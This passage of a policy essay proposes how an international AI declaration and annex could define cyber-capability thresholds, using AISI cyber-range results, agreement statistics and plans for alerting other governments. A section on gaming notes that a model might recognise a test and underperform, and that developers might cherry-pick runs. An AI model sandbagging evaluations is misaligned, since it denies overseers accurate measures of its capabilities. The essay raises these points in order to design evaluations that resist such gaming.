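Before governments rely on a taxonomy, they should find out how often independent classifiers agree when they use it. A raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two officials each label a tenth of all events reportable, entirely at random. They will agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

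kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the officials actually agree on 91 per cent, kappa is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The 96 per cent for travel and trade restrictions may be inflated for the same reason. If few outbreaks led to restrictions, "no" was nearly always the right answer.

A fair test of AI definitions would give officials in each country the same file on each case, limited to what was known at the time, and report agreement (kappa) separately for each class. The list of fifty events that American and Chinese officials could mark would work well for this test. Drafters could then repair the definition of any class with low agreement. Governments should also set the minimum acceptable score in advance, or they will be tempted to accept whatever score they get.

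The test has to run in several languages, because translation can change what a class covers without anyone noticing. For example, in its links to the two other versions of the September 2026 call, the office of the President of the Republic of Finland translates "frontier" as "most advanced" in Finnish but only as "advanced" in Swedish. Both are official languages of Finland, and the Swedish wording could cover many more models. Chinese adds another difficulty because one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so a translator has to work out whether an "AI safety incident" is an accident, an attack or either.

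Back-translation, in which a second translator puts the translated text back into the original language, catches crude errors. A better check is to compare how Chinese and English readers classify the same cases. If readers of each language agree well among themselves but poorly with readers of the other, the translation is a likely cause, though training and national interest could have the same effect. Drafters can add examples with settled classifications to each class, because examples tend to keep their meaning in translation better than adjectives do.

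### A response for each class and a date for revision

Officials who agree on a class of risk also need to know what it requires of them, and many existing schemes don't specify this. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 safety measures from 13 frameworks, only seven of which explicitly linked measures to risks. The names of measures are also used inconsistently. "Red teaming", roughly the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, refers to different actors and methods in different documents, so two governments could promise it and do different things.

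Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and governments would file their plans in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. This seems more useful than asking everyone to adopt the same response, because a country with a frontier developer has different things to do from a country without one.

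Plans also fail for mundane reasons. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, surveyed 133 of the national offices that report outbreaks to WHO. About half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases to help them apply the four questions. Nearly nine in ten considered the 24-hour limit reasonable, yet 40 per cent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before sending a report. An AI annex should therefore name an official in each country who can send an alert without asking a minister. Drills also help. Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025), in *Exercise Crystal*, report on annual exercises that WHO's Western Pacific office has run since 2008, in which an average of 99 per cent of national offices were reachable by email.

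Such systems are much less developed in AI governance. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

A taxonomy also needs a revision procedure, because AI tests go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. A declaration written that month might well have used that network as its threshold, but within eight months two models had completed a far harder network in every attempt.

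### The clause and the broken network

The harder network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

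The models began on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. They had to obtain a scrambled form of an administrator's password that would give them control of the research computers. Without human help, they devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model typically took about 15 hours and cost $168.

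In the September call, leaders wanted states to meet when models crossed capability thresholds, but did not specify any. One government could say that this result plainly crosses one. AISI considers it consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made its view of the result clear in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Another government could reply that a company's rating is not an international threshold, and that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect the public. The clause gives no basis for deciding between them, and the institution that would convene the meeting does not exist.

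OpenAI's definition is a better starting point. Under it, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The definition specifies what the model can do and how much help it has, but whoever applies it must decide what counts as "hardened" or "novel".

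Leaders could have written something like this in the declaration:

> To prevent large-scale disruption of essential services, we will consult each other when a frontier model can take control of a well-defended computer network without human help. The annex sets out how evaluators establish this. Any signatory may also request a consultation based on other evidence. A result below the annex's level does not mean a model is safe.

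The annex entry could then read:

1. Evaluators test the model with its usual tools and with its safeguards switched off.
2. The network has current security updates, the defences listed here and no planted way in. The model starts with an ordinary outsider's access and receives only a goal.
3. The model reaches the level if it succeeds in at least eight of ten runs. Evaluators fix the number of runs beforehand and count unfinished runs as failures.
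4. The evaluator's government alerts the other signatories within three days of a positive result, and technical officials confer within a week.
5. An evaluator from another country repeats the test on a different network within 30 days. If the result holds, ministers meet within two weeks to decide on warnings to operators of essential services, limits on access to the model, and help for countries that cannot run such tests.

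The numbers are illustrative, but a reader can now check the December finding against them.

### Test conditions

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the caveats in AISI's technical report, several of which matter under the draft.

| Condition in the draft | What happened with GPT-6.2 Astra | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Off | Yes |
| Only a goal, no human help | As required | Yes |
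| No planted way in | None | Yes |
| At least eight successes in ten | 12 in 12 | Yes |
| Current updates and listed defences | Updates from before September 2026; a Windows feature that protects passwords was off | Probably not |
| An ordinary outsider's access | A setup error let the model disguise its connections as internal ones | No |
| Confirmation by a second evaluator | None on a comparable network | No |

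So the draft does answer the question, but poorly. Read strictly, it wouldn't require anyone to send even the first alert, because a router in the test had the wrong settings. No sensible official would withhold a result of 12 successes in 12 for that reason.

The remedy is a looser test for the alert than for the ministers' meeting. Point 4 could require an alert when an evaluator believes that a model has reached the level or probably would have reached it under the stated conditions. Point 5 would stay strict. The December result would then have led to a technical meeting and a second test, but not yet to a ministers' meeting. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published on 1 December. With the three-day limit, the news would have come about two weeks earlier, around the time OpenAI released the model.

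A second evaluator may disagree because its test measures something else. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, which tests models, reports success on 63 per cent of its Easy challenges, 30 per cent of Medium, 39 per cent of Hard and none of Elite. These challenges use real software and hardware. A government that set its threshold at Elite would conclude that GPT-6 Astra had not crossed it, while one that relied on Zero Energy could conclude that it had. Difficulty labels are also an unreliable basis for a threshold, because the model did better on Hard than on Medium. The annex has to specify what the second test must contain as well as how hard it should be.

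Even a confirmed result would provide little evidence about harm. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff, human or artificial, who might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. Such evidence is acceptable for a promise to consult but would be a weak basis for a ban.

### Gaming and secrecy

A developer that wanted to avoid the alert could exploit chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 80 per cent. It will reach eight successes in ten runs only about 68 per cent of the time. If the developer can commission three separate sets of ten runs and submit whichever it likes, the chance of having at least one failing set is

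1 − 0.68³ ≈ 0.69

An annex that counted only submitted results would therefore miss this model more than half the time. Evaluators should register each test before it begins and report all of them.

A developer could also train a model to do badly on networks that resemble the official one, or a model might recognise a test and underperform. Changing the network without notice would make both harder. Governments can cheat in the other direction by building an easy network to embarrass a rival country's company. This is a reason to choose the second evaluator from another country.

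Those precautions require secrecy, which weakens the shared check that the annex is meant to provide, because other governments have to take the result on trust if evaluators publish nothing. But publishing the network's design would let developers train on it, and criminals might learn from the successful attacks. A reasonable compromise is to publish the conditions and the score, keep the network and the methods confidential, and give the second evaluator full access.

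The wording of a declaration cannot make a government reveal a discovery it prefers to keep secret, such as the weaknesses in cryptography. The draft also would not have bound the governments that mattered most in December. The list of signatories that the Finnish president's office published in September does not include the United Kingdom, whose institute had the evidence, or the United States, where OpenAI is based.

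### False alarms

Nearly two in three of the disease events that WHO's rule flagged were false alarms. Edelstein and colleagues judged this tolerable because missing a real emergency would be much worse and governments did not send many reports. Whether it would be tolerable for AI depends on what an alert costs. If a response costs C and would avoid a loss of L when the danger is real, it is worth making when

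probability that the danger is real > C ÷ L

Suppose an early response would avoid $50 million of damage. A conference call between specialists that costs $50,000 is worth holding if the chance of real danger exceeds one in a thousand. An emergency meeting of ministers that costs $5 million is worth holding only if that chance exceeds one in ten. This difference in thresholds is the argument for the draft's two stages, and for spending more on confirmation than on the alert.

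The formula does not account for embarrassment. In the survey by Anema and colleagues, 31 per cent of the national offices worried that contacting their counterparts in neighbouring countries early might needlessly alarm those countries' governments, and 28 per cent worried that contacting WHO might attract unnecessary media attention. Mengesha adds that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. Keeping the first alert confidential would help with these problems.

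Alerts can also become useless if they are too frequent, even when they are correct. If every leading model of 2027 can break into such a network, the draft would require a ministerial meeting for each release. The annex should therefore require a meeting only when a model first reaches a level, and then move to the next level or to a different question. That question could be whether anyone can download an equally capable model, since a developer can't restrict access to a model that people run on their own computers. According to AISI, open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI later measured narrower gaps but warned that they might not predict how soon open models would match the newest systems. Even if ministers met promptly, they might have only months before limits on access stopped working.

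### Who could maintain the definitions

Someone has to write the next level, and four kinds of body could do it.

The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. It has the widest geographical range of the four and could tell governments whether the evidence still supports their classes. But it assesses research in an annual report, does not prescribe policy, and does not run its own tests. A panel reporting once a year would have missed the whole interval between The Last Ones and Zero Energy.

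The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government institutes that run tests. The Paris Declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands, recognises that the network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable across countries. The network is the best candidate for writing and replacing tests, but its membership is a weakness. China was not among the founders, and Chinese officials may not accept a threshold that American and British testers wrote.

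The United States and China both take part in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has long experience in standardizing vocabulary. But an ISO standard usually takes about three years, and industry experts do much of the drafting. That pace suits a glossary or a format for reporting results, but it is far too slow for a test of AI models' hacking ability.

Only states can decide how many deaths make a risk severe, or promise to attend a meeting. But they are poorly suited to maintaining the technical details, because any state may have a company that benefits from a gap in them, and because amendments can be slow. Even the chemical weapons schedules took more than two years to amend after the Salisbury nerve agent attack.

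These strengths suggest dividing the work. The states would set the severity scale and the duties, the measurement network would propose tests, a standards body would keep the glossary, and the UN panel would review the results each year. So that no single government could block an update, a new test could take effect after 60 days unless a stated share of signatories objected. The International Maritime Organization changes many technical rules for ships in a similar way. China's absence from the network would still need a remedy, perhaps a joint drafting group with Chinese testing institutes for this annex alone.

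### What goes in the declaration and what in the annex

A workable dividing line is whether a change would alter what governments have promised or only how they find out that the promise applies. By that test, the declaration should contain:

- the purpose and the kinds of harm it is meant to prevent;
- the unit of classification and the severity scale;
- the duty to alert and consult;
- the right to raise evidence that the annex doesn't cover;
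- the names of the bodies that maintain the annex, and the limits of their power.

The annex should contain the tests and their conditions, the list of evaluators and contact points, the glossary in each language, the decided examples with the latest agreement scores, and the date of the next review.

Some items are both technical and political. Lowering the pass mark from eight in ten to one in ten, for example, could turn a rare ministers' meeting into a monthly one. A mark fixed in the declaration couldn't change until the next summit, but if testers had full control of it, they would decide how often ministers meet. The declaration could instead set a range, such as five to nine in ten, within which the network may move the mark without asking.
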